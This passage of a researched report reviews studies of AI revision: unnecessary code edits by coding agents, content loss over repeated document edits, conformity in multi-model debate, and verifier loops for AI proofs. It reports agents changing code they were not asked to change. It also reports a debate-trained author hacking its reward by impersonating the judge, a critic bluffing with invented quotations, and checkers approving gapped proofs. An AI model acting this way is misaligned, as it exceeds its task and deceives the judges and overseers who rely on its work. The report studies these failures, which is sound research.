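In real software projects, bug reports often stay open after someone has fixed the bug. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), agents received 200 real bug reports for programs that already contained the fix. The agents could add tests or documentation, but the right response was to leave the program itself alone. They changed the program anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Some did so even after finding that the problem no longer existed.

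The table gives the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the program alone. An unnecessary edit counted against the agent even if the program still worked, so these figures do not measure damage. They show how much the instructions affect how often the agent makes unnecessary edits.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to solve the problem | 56.5% | 36.5% |
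| Reproduce the problem, then solve it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then solve it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking agents to check for the bug helped only when the instruction also said they could leave the code alone. More reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

The most effective instruction, the option to do nothing, also made models more likely to leave failed fixes in place. In 150 other cases, the program contained a weaker model's failed fix and still needed work. Sonnet wrongly left the program alone in 70.7% of these cases when given only the bug report, and in 81.3% when given the option to do nothing. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. An instruction that lowers the damage rate can therefore lower the repair rate too, much as Wang-Lin and colleagues found when they suppressed the internal signal. The option did not reduce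 success on ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix.

### Changes that the bug did not require

Over-editing means changing more than the stated flaw requires. A revision can over-edit heavily and still pass every test. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured over-editing by inserting one or two small errors into each of 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair for each one.

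They split each function into tokens, meaning names, numbers and symbols, and counted how many a reviser had to insert, delete or replace to get from one version to another. Dividing by the length of the longer version gives a distance *d* between 0 and 1. Over-editing is then

excess distance = *d*(buggy version, model's repair) − *d*(buggy version, smallest repair)

The body of `sum_to` has 18 tokens, and the smallest repair inserts two, `+` and `1`, so its distance is 2/20, or 0.10. Suppose a reviser instead replaces the whole body with `return n * (n + 1) // 2`. That takes 16 token changes, a distance of 0.89, so the excess is 0.79. Both repairs return 10 for `sum_to(4)`. But the repaired loop returns 0 for `sum_to(-3)`, and the formula returns 3. A program that relied on the 0 would now get a different answer, and a test with only positive numbers would not reveal the change.

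One function in the experiment had a similar off-by-one error. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and new handling of missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. The table shows results for five models without extended reasoning. The last column shows the excess when the prompt also asked the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible".

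| Model | Passed the tests | Excess distance | Excess when asked to keep the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 0.285 |

Across 50 combinations of model and settings, asking models to preserve the original reduced average excess editing from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduced excess editing.

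A repair with a large excess can still be reasonable. A person examined 100 working repairs with large excesses and found that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternatives and 4 were unclear. Three experienced developers also compared pairs of repairs. When a majority agreed, they nearly always found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review.

The extra changes can affect what the program does. Of 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, GPT-5.5 classified 35% as changing the function's outputs or side effects in a way the tests did not catch. Other models' classifications agreed only moderately with GPT-5.5's on this category. Zhu, Lim and Kan compared only the code, so their results do not show how often a model's report left out the extra changes.

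*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem in lines of code. Its precision score is the share of changed lines that the repair needed, with some tolerance for extra lines. The researchers told every model to make minimal changes. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, at 76.1% and 75.7%, but their precision was 39.7% and 71.8%. A judge that looked only at test results would rate them about equally. The researchers had removed programs that most models repaired perfectly, so precision on everyday bugs is probably higher.

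When the team also gave models up to three attempts and showed them the test results, the models passed more tests and fixed more bugs, but their edits generally became no more precise. Test results can show a reviser that something is still wrong, but they don't discourage it from changing the rest of the program.

Training that rewards only passing tests can make over-editing worse. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to repair code. The table shows the results on Python.

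| Training | Repair worked | Repair worked with no more edits than the reference fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Reward for correct repairs | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Reward for correct repairs, with a penalty for larger edits | 91.2% | 81.6% |

On Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, rewarding only correctness cut the figure in the last column from 36.7% to 8.5%. With the penalty, it rose to 68.1%.

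Unneeded changes can also ruin a repair. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a real Java bug in which a loop stopped at the first unsuitable option instead of skipping it. The fix was to change `break` to `continue`. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. After ordinary training on example repairs, it fixed the bug but added an unnecessary check for empty values. It made the one-word change only after training that gave extra weight to copying code that should stay the same.

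### Documents that degrade over many edits

Tests can catch damage to programs, but other documents don't have them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures damage to these documents without human checkers by having a model do a task and then reverse it. For example, one instruction was to split an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and the next was to merge the files back in order of date. If the model does both perfectly, the result matches the original.

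The team built 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and programming. Each model made ten of these round trips in a row (20 edits), with a new session for each edit. A separate program for each field then scored how closely the content matched the original. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g did not lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g did.

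All 19 models lost content over 20 edits, about half of it on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, kept an average of 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%. Python was the main exception, since 17 of the models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved content that well in only 11 of the 52 fields.

About 80% of the total loss came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while the others left the document nearly intact. A user who found the first few edits clean could easily miss a later failure. Weaker models mostly deleted content, but the best ones mostly altered it, which may be harder to notice. For example, someone reading a recipe may notice that an ingredient is missing but not that a quantity is wrong.

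A short test can also give the wrong impression of a model. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi to 64.1%. Longer documents were damaged more. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of documents ten times as long.

In a simple setup, four models scored about six points lower on average with tools for reading files, writing files and running code than without them. GPT-5.4 lost only three points, and it used code for its edits more often than the others.

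These tasks were harder than most revisions that follow a critique. They often required restructuring a whole document, with unrelated files in the prompt, and nobody corrected errors between edits. A critic that changes one sentence has fewer chances to do damage. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says commercial systems can reduce such losses by verifying the work, but gives no figures. Models have also improved quickly. GPT-4o, 16 months older than GPT-5.4, kept only 14.7%.

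### Safeguards and their gaps

The simplest protection is to show a person the differences between the old version and the new one. This would expose the change from 200 g to 800 g of butter, even if the reviser's report left it out. But somebody has to read the differences, and a 60-line repair is too much to read for a one-line bug. The method also works badly when a task moves everything, as splitting and merging the accounts did, because almost every line appears as a change. And a list of differences shows that `sum_to` now uses a formula, but not that `sum_to(-3)` returns a different result.

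Another safeguard is to limit the size of an edit. Zhu, Lim and Kan told Qwen3-14B to change no more than three lines, which reduced its excess distance from 0.123 to 0.024. Its share of working repairs barely changed, from 79.0% to 79.3%, while milder requests brought it as high as 81.3%. However, all the bugs in this test had small repairs, and a three-line limit would prevent a reviser from fixing a bug that needed changes to twenty lines.

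Small edits can also do damage. In Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment, replacing one passage at a time did more damage than rewriting the whole program. Changing `n + 1` back to `n` would break `sum_to` with a two-token edit. Among working repairs with an excess above zero but no more than 0.1, GPT-5.5 judged that 18% had changed the function's outputs or side effects.

A system can also keep the original unless an external check favors the new version. Gao and colleagues tested this in 540 runs, half of them with a gate that accepted an edit only if it passed a set of tests. The gate eliminated all observed damage to functions that started out correct. But it also reduced the number of repairs to functions that started out wrong, and the method missed the overall target the team had set in advance. One possible reason is that the system discarded rejected edits, including any that had solved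 part of the problem.

A gate catches only the errors that its check can detect. The 60-line repair by GPT-5.4 would have passed, and so would the formula in `sum_to` if all the tests used positive numbers. Many kinds of document have no test to run. The reversible tasks that Laban and colleagues used are a clever substitute, but they don't cover most edits, which are supposed to leave the document different.

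Asking the reviser to write the check is risky. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for five kinds of task, such as playing a video game or managing a computer service, along with checks meant to detect failures. They then changed the conditions so that some programs failed. The checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52% to 89% of the failures in four of the five kinds of task. Codex could usually repair these failures when the researchers called it back, even if they didn't tell it what had changed.

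Codex wrote much better checks once it knew that only those checks would call it back. In one video game, the share of failures its checks missed fell from 69% to 6%. Three open models still missed 84% to 100% after the same explanation. These checks monitored programs in use rather than approving edits, but a test written by a reviser could have similar blind spots. If a critic both edits `sum_to` and writes the test for it, someone else should at least look at which numbers the test uses.

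## Debate with and without the right to change an answer

Researchers use the term "AI debate" for two procedures in which several models argue about the answer to a question. In judged debate, the answers stay fixed while a judge follows the arguments and decides. In revising debate, the models read one another's answers and update their own.

### Two procedures with one name

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed judged debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly:

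1. Two AI systems each answer the same question.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose the question is what the buggy `sum_to(4)` returns. One debater answers 10, and the other answers 6 and points out that the loop stops before it reaches 4. The judge only has to check how far the loop runs, not understand the whole program.

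In an analogy with complexity theory, a judge working alone can settle questions in NP, where a right answer has a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. In a first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents compete to convince a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

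Real debaters are not perfect, and a judge may prefer the more convincing answer to the more accurate one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that the most convincing answer is also the most accurate when the question is a system of equations, where it is easy to tell who won. This may not be true of a choice between two immigration policies.

Du and colleagues proposed revising debate in *Improving factuality and reasoning in language models through multiagent debate* (2023). It has no opponents and usually no separate judge:

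1. Several models answer the same question independently and give their reasons.
2. Each model reads the others' answers next to its own. The prompt asks it to treat their reasoning as additional advice and give an updated answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer wins.

Each model writes and revises only its own answer, and a vote takes the place of a judge. The models do not have to write critiques.

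When the final answer is decided by majority vote, revision can improve the result only if the right answer starts without a majority. If most of the models start with the right answer, a vote before any discussion would already be correct, so revision can only preserve that result or make it wrong.

### Answers that changed for the worse

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested debates in which models could change their answers, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Groups of three debated for two rounds. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a vote on the first answers to the final vote for five of the ten groups.

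| Group | Everyday knowledge | Academic subjects | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| One of each model | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 cases (ten groups, each tested on three sets of questions). Many of the changes are small enough to be noise, but the largest drops are hard to attribute to chance.

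Individual models also changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. Most groups started with more correct answers than incorrect ones, so this alone does not mean that the damage rate exceeded the repair rate.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, August 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three copies, playing a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether a source supported a claim. Each gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and could then revise. A fixed rule combined the final verdicts into the panel's label, which Ji compared with a single model's. Where the two differed, the panel was correct 54.3% of the time on RAGTruth, a set of AI answers that may contain invented statements. It was correct 50.2% of the time on a set of four-part claims and 29.6% on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia.

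These percentages do not measure how often discussion corrected a model's answer. The single model was GPT-5 mini, so a label could change just because a different model was judging. On another set of Wikipedia claims, the panel scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-5 mini but 1.3 points lower than a reasoning model. Ji also reports 3,792 changed labels on RAGTruth, where the panel gave only 3,000 verdicts, so the total may include the labels of individual panel members.

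Smaller judges did worse. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), three models with at most 14 billion parameters judged whether an answer was correct, then criticized one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. Accuracy fell in every configuration.

### Pressure from the majority

Wynn and colleagues found that a model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in its group shared it. Suppose two models answer that the buggy `sum_to(4)` returns 10, as the function's name suggests, while a third traces the loop and answers 6. The third model is then given two explanations for 10, which the prompt presents as advice. It might switch without finding a fault in its own reasoning, on the assumption that two models are more likely to be right than one.

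That assumption is reasonable if the models make independent mistakes, but similar models often make the same ones. In Ji's panel, the correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset.

The pattern may also have arisen because a question that only one model answers correctly is probably hard, and that model may have been partly guessing. Wynn and colleagues did not separate this explanation from social pressure. They did tell the models to maximize a payoff that only correct answers would earn, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

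*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports similar conformity among AI judges that discussed a case before giving their final verdicts. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%.

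Newer models may hold their positions more firmly. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had small committees, most of which included GPT-5.6 models, discuss 50 questions about political and social issues. Members' final choices matched their first ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The tone of the instructions affected what members said far more than what they chose. They reported strong agreement in at least 70.7% of replies when told to seek common ground, and in at most 19.3% when told to stress-test positions. So a transcript full of disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone reconsidered. The questions had no right answers, so the results can't show whether the models' firmness was good judgment.

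### Where revision helped

Debate with revision did much better on logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), teams of models had to work out which players in a puzzle were knights (who tell the truth), which were knaves (who lie), and which was a spy (who may do either). The models discussed one player at a time, and each could revise its answer after hearing the others. A puzzle counted as solved only if the team got every role right.

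| Players in the puzzle | Team's answer, before and after | Individual models' answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% → 69.3% | 35.3% → 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% → 46.7% | 27.1% → 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% → 36.0% | 22.7% → 44.9% |

GPT-5 broke ties in the team's answer, which may have inflated the team's gains, but the individual models improved too.

A model that began a round of discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered from a wrong majority in 34.4% of cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. Some early disagreement seemed to help, because teams that started without a clear majority tended to finish with higher accuracy after controlling for other factors.

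The puzzles may suit revision because a model can check an argument about a player against the other players' statements. One of the everyday-knowledge questions in Wynn and colleagues' experiment was about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing. The choices included "wearing out" and "falling apart", and no argument could settle the question conclusively.

Part of the gain on puzzles may have come from looking at each player again, not from reading the others' arguments. Wu and colleagues did not report a condition with the same extra steps but no exchange. In a comparison of this kind on WiCE, Ji found that panel members reached 83.6% accuracy when they could see the previous round and 78.8% when they could not.

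Using different models also helped. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but made no significant difference in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Among the copies, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often (16.5%) than judges in an incorrect minority adopted it (8.6%). In the mixed panels, the pattern reversed (11.1% and 27.8%).

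### A critic and a fixed answer

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested judged debate in a form close to the critique-only designs in earlier sections:

1. A strong model, the author, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle.
2. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution, agrees or disagrees with it, and gives reasons.
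3. In a full debate, the author and critic make further speeches. Neither may switch sides, and the solution stays as it is.
4. A weaker model, the judge, labels the solution correct or incorrect.

For comparison, the team used consultancy, in which the author defends its solution and nobody criticizes it. They also had the judge label the solution without any speeches.

They measured the judge with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". A judge that approves everything can have high accuracy but a low macro-F1. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 44%.

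In the table, the gain from full debate is relative to consultancy, and the gain from one critique is relative to the solution alone. Both are in percentage points of macro-F1. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Author and critic / judge | Task | Gain from full debate | Gain from one critique | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, full debate |
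|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges and made no detectable difference to the other two. The three it helped improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. The share of all solutions that they wrongly approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share they wrongly rejected hardly changed. Extra computing does not seem to explain the gain, since on code, adding a second consultant with its own solution did not significantly improve the larger Qwen pairing's result.

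### A tree that cannot exist

One of the programming problems gives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The sum is smallest when all the other nodes are children of the root. The root's subtree then has size *n*, and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes has a subtree of size 1, so the smallest sum is 2*n* − 1.

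The author's program ruled out a tree only if *s* was less than *n*. With three nodes, it would therefore accept a requested sum of 3, although the smallest possible sum is 5.

Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, produced a table of check marks, and approved the program. When a critic told it that the program used the wrong lower bound, the judge derived the bound itself, traced the case of three nodes and a sum of 3, and rejected the program. The program passed only 4 of 10 hidden tests, so the rejection was correct.

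The critic did not have to write a working program. It only had to make one claim that a weaker model could check.

### When a critic helps the judge

In the pairings where debate worked, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, but in two of them the critic did not help the judge. In those two, the critic was about as good as the unaided judge, so the judge had little to learn from it. In the other three, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic came within three points of the critic's own, so asking the critic for the verdict would have worked about as well. A separate judge is more valuable if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to deceive.

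A judge can also ignore a good criticism. In another problem, the gpt-oss author's program printed 4 for an input of 0 when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to this input, though it misstated the program's output. The judge wrongly claimed that the program contained a special rule for 0 and approved it with 99% confidence. The critic's presence seems to have discouraged this judge from checking, since its rate of checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% in full debate. Claude Opus classified the transcripts and no person reviewed its classifications, but a drop this large is unlikely to be an artifact.

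Elasky and colleagues could not separate the two conditions because they had only five pairings, and both conditions held in three and failed in the other two. They also found that the benefit of full debate shrinks as the judge improves. When they replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7.3 points. Both changes improved the judge's performance without a critic and left its performance with one about the same.

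The criticism also has to be relevant to what the judge is deciding. A post about the study, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes trial debates on math problems in which only the final answer counted. Models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could refute the reasoning and still be wrong to reject the answer.

### Why later speeches added nothing

In the three successful pairings, one critique worked about as well as a full debate. The judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and for the Claude models one critique cost about half as much per puzzle. Once a judge had checked an objection, more argument rarely changed its verdict.

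Some transcripts suggest another reason. In one logic puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in the author's grid as a 7 and rejected a correct solution. The author quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its claim. In a programming problem, a critic left out a step while tracing correct code, then repeated the trace after the author pointed out the omission. The rules probably contributed, because a debater that noticed its mistake after a rebuttal could not switch sides.

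Rebuttals can matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on math problems as both author and critic, with the weaker Flash-Lite as judge. The author's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favor, the critic received the rest, and neither received a reward for being right.

Without a critic, the author learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it was inserting comments that impersonated the judge in nearly all its answers. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

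The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. A critic still helped, and letting the author reply helped further. The critic had learned to bluff this judge by inventing quotations and claiming the author had misread the question. A reply may help more against a critic like this than against the untrained critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

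A critic can learn to exaggerate flaws even if it can never edit the work. In the main experiment, one version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did, because its reward depended on the author losing. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing more. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

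### Judges that gained little from debate

Carro and colleagues tested debate before a judge on 100 questions about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the results for weaker AI judges were mixed. The table shows results for the judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

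| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most judges already knew most of the answers, which left little room for improvement. When the team told half the judges to start from a false belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 and 10 points on average, but Claude Sonnet 4 and two others did not change significantly.

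Carro and colleagues' results may differ from Elasky and colleagues' because of what the judge could check. A judge can trace a program on a small input, but can't verify from a transcript what happened to a supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues also required one debater to defend a falsehood, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution.

### A verdict or an answer

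Debate with revision produces an answer, but judged debate produces only a verdict on one, so somebody would still have had to fix the tree program after the judge rejected it. None of these studies ran both designs with the same models on the same tasks, so the losses in Wynn and colleagues' groups and the gains of Elasky and colleagues' judges don't show that debate works better when nobody can revise.

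The two designs could also work together, because a reviser could use the judge's verdicts to decide which answers to leave alone. In the larger Qwen pairing, the author solved about 74 of 100 problems. A reviser that reworked all 100 solutions would need a repair rate 2.8 times its damage rate to fix as many solutions as it broke. Given one critique, the judge rejected about 18 of the 26 wrong solutions and 3 of the 74 correct ones. If the reviser reworked only the rejected solutions, it would need a repair rate less than a fifth of its damage rate to do the same. The 8 wrong solutions that the judge approved would stay wrong, and the wrong ones it rejected might be harder than average to repair.

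## Separate checkers and revisers in AI mathematics

AI systems that write mathematical proofs already send only rejected work back for revision. Models rarely get a hard proof right the first time, so these systems revise heavily. They also check strictly, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Several don't let the checker fix the proofs it reads. A Chinese model that writes, checks and revises its own proofs has also done very well.

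### Five clean passes

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for high-school students with six problems, each of which requires a full proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a loop that solved five of the six problems from 2025. It did so with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5:

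1. The model writes a solution. If it can't finish, it should present what it can prove instead of guessing.
2. It reviews and improves the draft. This step mainly provides more room to reason, since Gemini almost always used up its limit in step 1.
3. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, checks each step and writes a bug report.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken complaints.
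5. The model revises the solution using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes verification five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

The verifier criticizes and judges proofs but may not revise them. Its prompt forbids it to "correct the errors or fill the gaps". It must classify faults as critical errors, which break the argument, or justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the proof doesn't establish it. After a critical error, it skips every step that depends on the error. When it finds a gap, it records it, assumes the missing claim, and checks the rest. This lets it examine a whole proof without fixing any of it.

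The author doesn't have to accept every complaint. If it disagrees with one, the instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage so readers won't misunderstand it, much as researchers do when a referee misreads their paper.

For comparison, an independent group called MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick its best. Scores ranged from 21.4% for Grok-4 to 38.1% for GPT-5. MathArena also ran the loop on a contest for university students, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%. These are large gains, but the loop differed from the baselines in its prompts, extra reasoning and repeated attempts. Huang and Yang did not test a version whose verifier could make corrections, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from forbidding them.

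Requiring five passes helps most if the verifier's mistakes are independent. If it overlooks a certain flaw 20% of the time, it would then overlook that flaw five times in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. But a correct proof that draws a false complaint 10% of the time would pass all five checks only 59% of the time. If the verifier overlooks the flaw because it misunderstands a theorem, it will probably do so on every pass, and five checks will be little better than one. Huang and Yang's impression from long use was that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure this.

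### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar loop to research. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, describe its three parts, which all use the same underlying model. A generator proposes a solution and a verifier gives one of three verdicts:

- **Correct:** the solution becomes the final output.
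- **Minor fixes needed:** a reviser changes the solution and returns it to the verifier.
- **Critically flawed:** the generator starts again.

The reviser therefore never approves its own repair, and it doesn't have to patch an argument that can't be fixed. Aletheia can also report that it failed to find a solution, which spares mathematicians from reading bad proofs.

Aletheia scored about 46% on a set of PhD-level exercises, while the underlying model alone reached about 38% at best, even with much more computing. Aletheia could also search the web, so the loop may not account for the whole difference. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia also produced a research paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention.

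A larger trial shows how much a separate verifier can miss. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a news article about Aletheia, it returned proposed solutions to 212 of them, and mathematicians could give a clear grade to 200 of these solutions. They found 137 wrong. The other 63 were correct under some reading of the problem, but only 13 were correct under the intended reading. Most of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

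Open problems are a harsh test for a verifier because a model will produce few correct proofs and many wrong ones. The revision loop makes this worse by giving a wrong proof several chances to pass. If each revised version is still wrong and has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within ten rounds is about 40%. A loop that stops at the first approval will therefore tend to find errors the verifier misses, even if the reviser isn't trying to exploit them.

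### A final checker with permission to repair

Aletheia's next major test included a checker that could rewrite proofs. FirstProof is a set of ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the agent on them, A and B, which used different base models. After each proof had passed Aletheia's own verifier, the team sent it to Gemini 3 Deep Think for a final review. The reviewer had to criticize the proof, give a verdict, and then act on it:

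- If the proof was correct, the reviewer left it unchanged.
- If the proof was wrong, the reviewer explained the fatal flaw and did not write a new one.
- If the proof was fixable, the reviewer wrote a complete corrected version. The prompt ruled out merely listing the fixes.

No other model checked the corrected versions, so this reviewer worked at level five of the permission scale. It rejected one proof and forwarded twelve, six from each agent.

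The reviewer marked ten of the twelve proofs correct and rewrote the other two, both from agent A. Experts later agreed with the reviewer on eight of the ten, although they were divided on one of those eight. They judged one of the rewritten proofs correct and the other critically flawed.

The flawed proof concerned a symmetry of a geometric space that moves every point and undoes itself when applied twice, so it sorts the points into pairs. The proof's conclusion was that the space's Euler characteristic, a number that describes its shape, must be even. A standard rule gives this result, but only if the space is finite in a certain sense, which had not been proved. The reviewer's polished version contained this gap, which the reviewer had either introduced or kept from the original while fixing something else.

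Two repairs are far too few to estimate how often revision repairs or damages a proof. The case does show how another check might have helped. Inside Aletheia, a revised proof goes back to the verifier, but after the final review, the proofs went directly to the human experts.

### Filling a gap without editing

A checker that is inclined to repair proofs can do harm even if it never edits them. As it reads, it may fill a gap in a proof with its own reasoning, conclude that the argument works, and approve the proof with the gap still in it.

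Take the corrected `sum_to`, and suppose an author claims that it returns n(n + 1)/2 for every whole number n. The proof has two steps:

1. For n = 1, the function returns 1, and so does the formula.
2. If the two agree for some positive n, they also agree for n + 1, because both increase by n + 1.

A helpful checker might assume the author meant positive numbers, silently add that condition, and pass the proof. But the claim also covers negative numbers, where it is false. For n = −3, the function returns 0 but the formula gives 3. A strict checker would report that the two steps prove the claim only for positive n. The author could then narrow the claim or change the function.

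The mental repair is harder to detect than a written one. If the checker had added "for positive n" to the text, a reader could see the change and object. When the checker approves the text without adding the condition, the reader can't tell that the checker assumed it.

Gap-filling is hard to eliminate because reading mathematics requires some of it. No published proof spells out every step, and Huang and Yang note that a minor gap can be just a concise argument. Experts also have trouble judging gaps. On one FirstProof problem, three experts quickly judged agent A's proof correct, but closer reading revealed gaps in important places, and Feng and colleagues changed the grade to inadequate. On agent B's proof of the same result, five of seven experts said correct and two said incomplete. The seven essentially agreed about the mathematics but differed over how much detail a proof may leave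 out.

### Checkers that may not repair

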